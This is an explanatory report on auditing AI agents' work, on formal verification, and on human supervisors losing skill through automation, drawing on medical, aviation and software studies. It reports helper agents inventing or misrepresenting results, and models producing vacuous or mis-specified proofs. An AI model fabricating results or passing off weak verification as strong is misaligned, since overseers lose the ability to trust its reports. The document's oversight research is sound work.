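When a project has no score to inflate, auditing it depends on expert judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

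The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote code to reproduce every result, but both papers failed. The authors scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. In the second project, the agent was supposed to design a way to detect when a model's data has changed. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

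AI reviewers had already raised many of the same faults while the agents were working. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. But it usually gave a "Weak Reject" to papers the experts thought were clearly bad, and it listed the fatal problems among many small ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The human experts were better at recognizing which faults were fatal, even when they found no new ones.

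This comparison has limits. The experts knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. Human review is unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues note that two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, disagreed on about a quarter of decisions when given the same papers. The experts in this study had also worked on their questions for months, which few company auditors will have done.

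Newer models may do better, but their work still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for employees.

### When a proof replaces the review

Formal verification can establish some properties of software without anyone having to sample jobs or read code. Someone writes down a precise property, such as "this program never crashes", and constructs a mathematical proof that the program has it. A separate program checks the proof. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input that the property mentions.

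Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It also found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that use these libraries. They show that each program finishes normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes on a modeled processor and operating system.

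The machine does this better than any human auditor, since nobody could check all those inputs. People still have to decide whether this was the right property to prove. A payment library could refund $400 instead of $40 without crashing. A company might also use a library in a way that none of the test programs do.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain what can go wrong when a language model writes everything and nobody reviews it. The proof may be about a simplified model of the program that differs from the real code. Anthropic's proofs are about the compiled code, which should reduce this problem. The specification, which states what the program should do, may also not match what people want. Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise verification needs, but their examples are convincing.

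In one example, a model translated the false statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, showed that a high verification rate can be misleading. They used another group's published method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. On one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the solutions. Of the accepted solutions, 94.7% contained no condition that the result had to satisfy, and only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately written specification.

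The checker had still proved something about these programs, for example that they eventually stop. A proof that doesn't refer to a specification can also be useful, because a programmer can write a meaningful condition directly into the code. But a manager who heard that 99% of the programs were "verified" would probably assume much more than the checker had shown.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which required every proof to refer to a specification. Depending on the set of problems, 11% or 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would still meet the specification.

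An auditor can test a specification much as a company tests an auditor, by checking whether wrong answers get through. For the payment upgrade, the specification might be that no customer receives the same refund twice and that the total paid never exceeds the total owed. The finance manager could notice that software that pays nobody would meet both conditions. Checking the conditions this way is a far better use of the manager's time than reading forty files of code.

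Mathematicians have a related problem when AI translates a written proof into formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the formal proof can differ from the written argument. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. The checked result still stands, but the check is not a review of the written argument.

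### AI tools for auditors

AI can also help with the parts of an audit that no proof covers. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code and tested it partly on bugs people had deliberately inserted. The model caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers. People who used it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The model is now far out of date, but the experiment is a good template because it compared people, the tool, and both together.

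More recent results are mixed. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. But when reviews conflicted, both agents gave too much weight to an external AI reviewer that was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Tolmach and Klaus cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

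Even a tool with that miss rate would be useful. If an auditor notices half of all errors and a tool notices three quarters, and their misses are unrelated, together they notice 87.5%. If 1% of jobs are wrong, the company would then need 341 audits instead of 598 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The benefit is smaller if their misses are related. The company can test for this by having auditors check some planted errors with the tool and others without it.

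The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the tool should look for possible faults and a person should decide how much each one matters. The tool should give the exact line or record behind each criticism, so that the auditor can check it without repeating the search. It could also be required to name the one fault most likely to make the work unusable, instead of listing forty.

### Harm that an audit can't undo

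An audit comes after the work, so some of the harm it finds will be permanent. If an agent sent customer records to the wrong company, the auditor can find out which records were sent and who received them, but can't get them back. A new rule may prevent the same mistake in future, but it does little for the customers whose records were sent.

The delay matters even for smaller errors. Suppose the new software processes 1,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A fault that begins just after an audit will affect about 300 refunds before the next one if audits are monthly, or about 70 if they are weekly. If the bank can reverse the payments, fixing the errors is mostly extra work, but customers who received too much may already have spent the money.

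The company can sometimes audit work before it takes effect by delaying the final step. It could hold the first 59 refunds for a day and have someone compare them with the bank's records before any money leaves. If 5% of refunds were wrong, an auditor who noticed every error would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This check would probably miss a fault that affects one refund in a thousand, so the company would still need to limit how much the agent can pay out in a day. An action that the company can neither delay nor reverse needs a block or a person's approval beforehand, however good the audits are.

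## How supervisors lose skill when machines do the work

The engineer who audits the payment upgrade can recognize a wrong refund partly because they spent years writing refund code by hand. If agents write that code from now on, the engineer may be a worse auditor in three years, and a colleague who joins next spring may never become a good one.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens in industrial plants, where computers were taking over control from human operators. Her main argument has three premises:

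1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. Doing the routine work was what kept the operator skilled.
3. The operator stays to deal with abnormal conditions, which take more skill than routine ones.

If all three are true, automation makes people worse at the job it leaves them.

Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks.

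For the second, she pointed out that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She also thought people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the result, so a classroom course can't replace practice.

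The third premise is that an operator usually has to take over because something is wrong, so the standard actions may not work. At that moment the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Skill loss is still a problem when someone only monitors the plant and calls a supervisor, because that person has to know what correct behavior looks like and the supervisor may also be out of practice. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

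Bainbridge's paper argues from examples and reports no experiment of its own. The argument fits AI agents fairly well, but the computers of 1983 ran the plant in normal conditions and left the difficult cases to people, whereas an agent may also diagnose most failures. The engineer is then left with only the failures that the agent can't fix or doesn't notice. These are rarer than the ones Bainbridge had in mind, so the engineer gets even less practice. However, a company can sometimes give a difficult failure to a second agent, which no plant manager could do in 1983.

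The second premise needs evidence, because people might keep a skill for years without practice, or keep it by watching a machine closely.

### Lost skill, missing skill and deference

An engineer who misses an agent's mistake may have lost the skill to find it, may never have had that skill, or may not have used it because the agent's answer sounded confident. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) similarly distinguish reviewers whose skills have declined from those who defer to the machine, which is a form of automation bias.

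A company could tell these cases apart by testing the engineer on planted faults, first without an agent and then with one that sometimes gives a wrong diagnosis.

| | Working without the agent | Working with an agent that is sometimes wrong | Earlier unaided results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | Finds few faults | Misses many of its errors | Found most faults |
| Never had the skill | Finds few faults | Misses many of its errors | Found few faults |
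| Defers to the agent | Finds most faults | Misses many of its errors | Found most faults |

The difference matters because extra practice won't help someone who already finds the faults when working alone. Most companies could not fill in the last column because they never tested their engineers before they started using agents.

Skills fade when people stop using them. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies of people who had stopped practicing a skill they had learned. Performance had dropped by about 0.1 standard deviations on average within a day of training, and by about 1.4 after more than a year, which would put an average person below roughly 92% of those who had just finished training. The drop was larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and larger for tasks that demand accuracy than for those that demand speed. Checking an agent's code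 is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so the skill is probably among those that fade more.

The figure of 1.4 is a poor forecast for a senior engineer because it describes people who stopped using a skill completely, often soon after learning it. The engineer has years of experience and still reads code every day.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most direct evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors commonly measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

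Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

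Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), about 39 fewer patients than at the earlier rate. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Some other measures barely changed. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and found cancer in eight patients afterward, compared with six before. The rate fell much more among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%), whose change could be due to chance. It also fell furthest at the two centers where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend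 to be followed by more ordinary ones.

#### What else could explain the fall

Every center in the study introduced AI, so there is no comparison group without it, and anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Counting those with AI, colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

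A further result makes me-too explanations of this kind hard to dismiss.

In the second period, doctors working with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also below the earlier unaided rate, though the difference could be due to chance. If the tool helps at all, one would expect a higher rate, unless these patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some randomized trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

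Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months are unlikely to have undone 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, which is closer to deference than to lost skill.

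In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a third reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole surface of the colon or deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

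#### After the AI is gone

A larger Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

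| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

The Polish study tested doctors who still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. This would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. It is little comfort to a company that uses agents, because its engineers are in the same position as the Polish doctors. They work with the agent every day and must suddenly manage without it.

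The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI also did not decline, but the doctors in that study had just as much time to improve for other reasons.

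Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cited only the Polish study as evidence that unaided skill declines, and concluded that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right, because there is some evidence that experienced doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, but very little that they stay worse.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

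Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flight hours each on average. All had trained thoroughly in flying by instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows pilots which control inputs to make.)

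The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Those who flew the approach to landing without automated aids seldom strayed far from their assigned path, speed or altitude, and they quickly noticed when they did.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the flight management computer, they had to track their own position and work out each next step using radio beacons, which none of them had practiced recently. Nearly all could still tune the equipment correctly, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average miss was 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and found that the pilots had trouble recognizing failures unaided. One of the failures was a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong, similar to what the crew of Air France 447 had faced.

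About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds had wandered from the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. The study had 16 pilots and no earlier test of them for comparison, so this conclusion remains a plausible guess.

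Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, were less reassuring about hand-flying. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only the basic instruments, and compared captains and first officers on short and long routes. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. According to Gan and Gan's summary, recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school.

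The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they measured different things. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how precisely pilots followed the path, while Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, such as those of more than 10 knots or 300 feet. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within those limits. Casner and colleagues also found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying performance, but their sample of 16 pilots was too small to rule one out.

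Haslbeck and Hörmann tested each pilot once, so they could not measure whether anyone's skill declined over time. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in ways other than recent practice. Still, the importance of recent practice is a problem for a company that relies on its senior engineers' years of experience. An engineer with 20 years of experience who last diagnosed a payment failure alone in 2024 may do worse than one with five years who did it last month.

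### Skills that never form

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their work before they had the machines. People who start now may learn with an agent from the first day.

In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how using AI affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

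The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had worked without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which is the ability a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference. The engineers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably part of why they learned more.

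How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | Typical quiz score |
|---|---|
| Had it write all the code, relied on it more and more, or kept asking it to fix errors | Below 40% |
| Asked it about concepts, asked for explanations along with code, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood | 65% or more |

The engineers chose their own way of working, and some of these groups had only two to four people. Those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The experiment covered one short session, and Gan and Gan caution that it doesn't measure whether people get worse at a checking task over the long term. The experiment does show that people can finish a job with AI without learning enough to check the work, which is worrying if their next job is to supervise an agent that does the same work.

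Learning with AI doesn't always weaken skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally, though it studied only six doctors. A tool that marks a polyp still leaves the trainee to examine and judge it, and may teach them what to look for, whereas an assistant that writes the finished program leaves much less to learn from.

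### Fewer junior engineers

Some future supervisors may never get the chance to learn the work. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes an Anthropic study as finding that, since early 2025, the junior share of the company's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. The Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 reported that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

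These figures are shares, and the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors doubled even though their share fell by a third. So Anthropic may be training more beginners than before, though far fewer than its size would once have implied. A fast-growing company might also want experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing.

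There are signs of a similar change elsewhere. Fortune (2025) described a Stanford study that found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for experienced hires by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. If Clark is right, each company has a good reason to hire people who already have that intuition. But most of these people developed it by doing junior work, usually at another company's expense, so if every company hires only experienced people, nobody will train their successors.

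The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a company needs ten senior engineers to oversee its agents, two leave each year, and half of the juniors it hires become senior after six years. It has to hire four juniors a year. If it cuts this to one, nothing goes wrong for six years. After that it gains a senior engineer every other year while still losing two a year, so four years later it has only four left. Nobody can say whether it will need fewer supervisors by then because agents have improved, or more because it runs more agents. If it does need them, hiring more juniors in the sixth year would be too late, because they would take another six years to become senior.

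### Which skills a supervisor can afford to lose

People have given up many skills to machines without regretting it. Van de Sande and colleagues compare the change in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilots. A clerk who has forgotten long division can still notice that a $40 refund has come out as $4,000, because that depends much more on having a sense of what a refund should be than on division.

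The example suggests sorting skills by whether a supervisor uses them to judge the work or only to produce it:

| Skill in the payment upgrade | What it is for | Can the engineer lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the exact commands of the payment library | Writing code by hand | Probably, since anyone can look them up |
| Following unfamiliar code | Authorization and audit | No |
| Working out how two simultaneous payments could cause a double refund | Detecting anomalies and auditing | No |
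| Restoring the old version by hand | Takeover | Only if a tested automatic fallback exists |

Manual skill can be essential in one job and expendable in another. A pilot needs to be able to fly by hand if the autopilot can disconnect in the middle of the ocean, but an engineer doesn't need to type quickly under pressure if the release automatically returns to the old version.

The ability to judge work may depend on experience producing it. The engineer may recognize the double refund only because they once wrote code that caused one. If so, the company can't keep the second and third skills in the table if it lets engineers stop writing code.

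The evidence is mixed. In colonoscopy, doing the work and checking it are largely the same, since a doctor has to search for polyps to check whether the AI missed any. A doctor who can no longer search well therefore can't check well. In flying, the two are separate. The pilots in the simulator kept most of their hand-flying skill but got worse at navigation, so hand-flying evidently didn't preserve their thinking skills. In the programming experiment, two people had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and they did well on the quiz. This suggests people can learn to judge code they didn't write, but two people are too few to prove it.

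Gan and Gan point out that the existing evidence doesn't isolate whether a change in practice alters how well people later detect errors on their own. Showing that engineers who write more code also find more faults wouldn't settle the question, because better engineers may do more of both.

A large company could test what practice supervisors need to keep their skill by randomly dividing 120 engineers who have written payment code into three groups. For six months, one group would write a tenth of its code by hand, one would spend the same hours diagnosing old failures without an agent, and one would only supervise. All three would then look for the same planted faults without help. If the group that diagnosed failures did as well as the group that wrote code, the company could drop hand-coding and keep the diagnosis. If the group that only supervised did just as well, supervision itself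 may be enough practice, at least for six months and for people who already know the work. The company would have to repeat the test with engineers who had never written payment code, because they have no earlier skill to draw on.

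## Keeping human checkers able to check

A company that knows which skills its engineers need still has to decide how much practice to pay for. Suppose a monitoring program and the engineers both review every change that agents make to the payment code. Then the program goes down for a week, or the agents start using a programming language that it can't read. The company's plan is for the engineers to check the changes alone. Whether that works depends on how many errors they can find without the program, which Gan and Gan call verification capacity.

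### Why a better checker can leave less skill behind

While the program works, it catches many errors whether or not the engineers are skilled. If the program improves, an extra hour of practice for the engineers prevents fewer errors than before, but the company loses just as much output. The company therefore cuts practice. The managers in Gan and Gan's model do this even though they know that skills fade and take this into account.

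The model uses d′, the measure of how well a checker tells bad cases from good ones. If several sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² = B + K + G

B is what people without special training can detect, K is the engineers' specialized skill, and G is the program's contribution, which falls to zero when it fails. If the engineers may stop at most 5% of harmless changes, the share of errors they miss is

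m = Φ(1.645 − d′)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. Gan and Gan's result depends on one condition:

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

More skill always reduces misses, but under this condition it reduces them less when the program is better. The table shows how large the difference can be when B is 0.25 and K rises from 2 to 3.

| Program | Errors found when K = 2 | Errors found when K = 3 | Gain |
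|---|---|---|---|
| Down (G = 0) | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Weak, working (G = 2.25) | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Strong, working (G = 16) | 99.57% | 99.70% | 0.13 points |

If the program is down a fifth of the time, the extra skill raises average detection by 8.4 points with the weak program but only 2.5 points with the strong one, so training that costs the same brings less than a third of the benefit.

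The condition doesn't hold for tools that make expert interpretation more valuable, for example by pointing out a strange pattern that only an expert can explain. It can also fail when the company allows a false alarm rate below about 2.3% and people and the program together find fewer than half the errors. The argument also assumes that engineers contribute even when the program is working properly. If they mattered only during failures, a better program would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

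### A simulated failure

Gan and Gan ran a simulation in which an organization decides in each period how much practice and training to pay for. The organization bears the full cost of every missed error, so it has no reason to neglect safety at someone else's expense. The checker is unavailable 20% of the time. Gan and Gan chose all the values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real workplace.

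| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Using the best automated checker instead of the worst raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But when the checker first fails after a long period without trouble, detection is 21.5% with the best checker, compared with 75.0% with the worst. People with no special training would find 12.6%. The gap between the best and worst checkers narrows to about 6 points within ten periods because the organization starts rebuilding at once.

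The organization with the best checker is acting sensibly by its own standard, because over a long simulated history it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the worst checker. When the checkers fail, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. These averages hold only if errors are equally common at all times. A software update could both disable the checker and introduce faults, and an attacker could wait for a failure before acting, so failures may matter more than their length suggests.

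How long failures last also affects when training people is most useful. Suppose two programs are each down 20% of the time, but one fails at random for a day at a time, while the other works for months and then stays down for weeks. With the second program, a company has less reason to train people beforehand and more reason to train them once a failure has begun. In the simulation, when failures came at random, the benefit of a first unit of skill was always 2.46. When failures lasted, it was 1.98 while the program worked and 4.38 while it was down. But training that starts after a failure has begun is too late for the first decisions.

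The simulation shows that this can happen to a sensible organization, but not how often it does. The colonoscopy and pilot studies did not measure whether a better tool led anyone to practice less. Gan and Gan propose testing this by giving a checking tool to teams in random order and then testing them without it.

### How large a reserve to hold

Instead of minimizing its average cost, a company could set a minimum, such as finding half of all errors even when the program is down. Let K* be the skill this requires. Engineers lose some skill in every period, and new training takes time to have any effect, so the company must start with more than K*. Without any training already under way, it needs

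K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts.

Suppose the required skill is 1, engineers lose 10% of their skill per period, and training begun on the day of the failure first helps four periods later (L = 4). The company has to cover the present period and the next three. If it starts with a skill of 1, that falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, which is too low from the second period onward. It needs to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and then 1.000. The exponent is L − 1 because the engineers do their first period of checking before they lose any skill.

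The reserve needed grows quickly with the delay before training helps. If that delay were twelve periods, the company would need to start with 3.19, so shortening the training might be cheaper than holding so much spare skill. Training that is already scheduled reduces the reserve needed. If it adds 0.1 in each of the three following periods, it exactly replaces the losses, and a starting level of 1 is enough. Checking by hand during the failure may also slow the loss, in which case the formula overestimates the reserve needed.

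### Estimating the reserve with unaided tests

A company can estimate all these quantities from tests in which engineers look for planted errors among sound changes. Suppose its engineers, working without the program, find 50% of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the sound changes. Their d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645, and its square is 2.71. If people without special training have a squared d′ of 0.25, the engineers' specialized skill K is 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46.

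The company then sets a target of finding 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, which requires a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Squaring that gives 8.56, and subtracting the same 0.25 leaves a K* of 8.31. The engineers have less than a third of the skill they would need. With the program running, they find 91.1% of errors, so they would have appeared to meet the target if the company had tested them with the program on.

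The same cases can be used to test the program. In this example, the engineers' squared d′ rises from 2.71 to 8.96 when they use the program, so the program adds 6.25. If the program scores 10 alone, some of that is lost when the engineers use it. The engineers and the program may notice the same errors, or the engineers may defer to the program when it is wrong. Some loss is also normal if the program reports only "pass" or "fail" instead of a score. Retesting the program on recent work can also reveal silent failures, such as continuing to approve changes in a language it can't read.

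The company can estimate q by retesting engineers after a stretch with little practice. If K drops from 2.46 to 2.09 in one period, q is 0.85. If engineers practiced in the meantime, the company needs records of that practice to separate what they lost from what they regained. It can estimate L from records of how long trainees took to become competent.

A drop that small is hard to measure. With 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the standard error is about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for its square, which is more than twice the drop. The test can easily show that engineers are far below a 90% target, but measuring how fast they lose skill requires more cases, longer gaps between tests, or results pooled across many people. At three minutes per change, reviewing 200 changes already takes an engineer ten hours.

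Some of the planted errors should be unfamiliar, because the program may fail just when the agents move on to a new kind of work.

### What can replace a human reserve

A company sometimes needs little or no human skill in reserve because something else protects it during a failure, so Gan and Gan don't argue that people should do as much of the checking as possible.

The company could add a second automated checker, but it has to work when the usual one fails. If both rely on the same wrong table of exchange rates, they will approve the same wrong refunds. The company might also bring in outside experts, if they can arrive before the next important decision.

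A company could also wait, either by holding refunds for a day while it repairs the program or by suspending the payment upgrade altogether. Waiting works well for software releases, which can usually be delayed a week, but much less well for a hospital whose patients need a diagnosis today.

An organization whose checker fails can reject more work instead of carrying on as before or stopping. In the simulation, the organization with the best checker found 21.5% of errors when the checker first failed. If it had accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it would have found 50.6% with the same people. Its engineers would have stopped 200 out of 1,000 harmless changes instead of 50. That wastes a lot of work, but for a few days it may be less of a burden than years of extra practice. Accepting more false alarms also lowers the skill needed to find 90% of errors, from 8.31 to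 4.26.

### Practice rules in nuclear plants and airlines

Two industries already require people to practice, although neither sets the amount by measuring how many errors people can find.

The US federal regulation *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep their licenses active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of the hours in a quarter of 40-hour weeks. During these shifts, the operator must hold a crew position that requires a license and be responsible for its duties. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to those duties.

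Operators learn little about emergencies from quiet shifts, so the regulations also require training and tests. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* lists an annual operating test, a written examination, and consecutive requalification programs of at most two years each. Under the standard program, operators practice starting up and shutting down the reactor every year, along with handling failures such as a loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater. They can use a simulator for anything they don't do at the plant. Operators who do badly go into an accelerated program. If the regulator approves, a plant may replace the standard program with one based on its own analysis of the job.

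These requirements may soon change, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules that would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final version is planned for March 31, 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

US airline pilots have a lighter requirement. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, they must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of airplane within the previous 90 days. An approved simulator counts. A pilot who lapses has to make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and a landing from an instrument approach in the lowest visibility for which the airline has approval. Relief pilots on international flights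 routinely renew their landings in a simulator, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

The three landings required by the 90-day rule do little to maintain the skills that failed in the accidents and experiments described earlier. The copilots of Air France 447 had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and the pilots in the simulator study had trouble working out their position without the computer. Pilots could meet the rule throughout their careers without practicing either skill. A company that copied the rule might have each engineer approve three agent-written changes per quarter, which would show little more than that the engineers still had access to the system.

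#### Encouraging practice without measuring it

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert urging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually and had not determined whether airlines had followed its advice.

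The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. The auditors cited a 2010 study in which pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 out of 5, depending on the maneuver, when they needed a 4 to meet the FAA's standards. The researchers attributed the low scores partly to a decline in manual skill.

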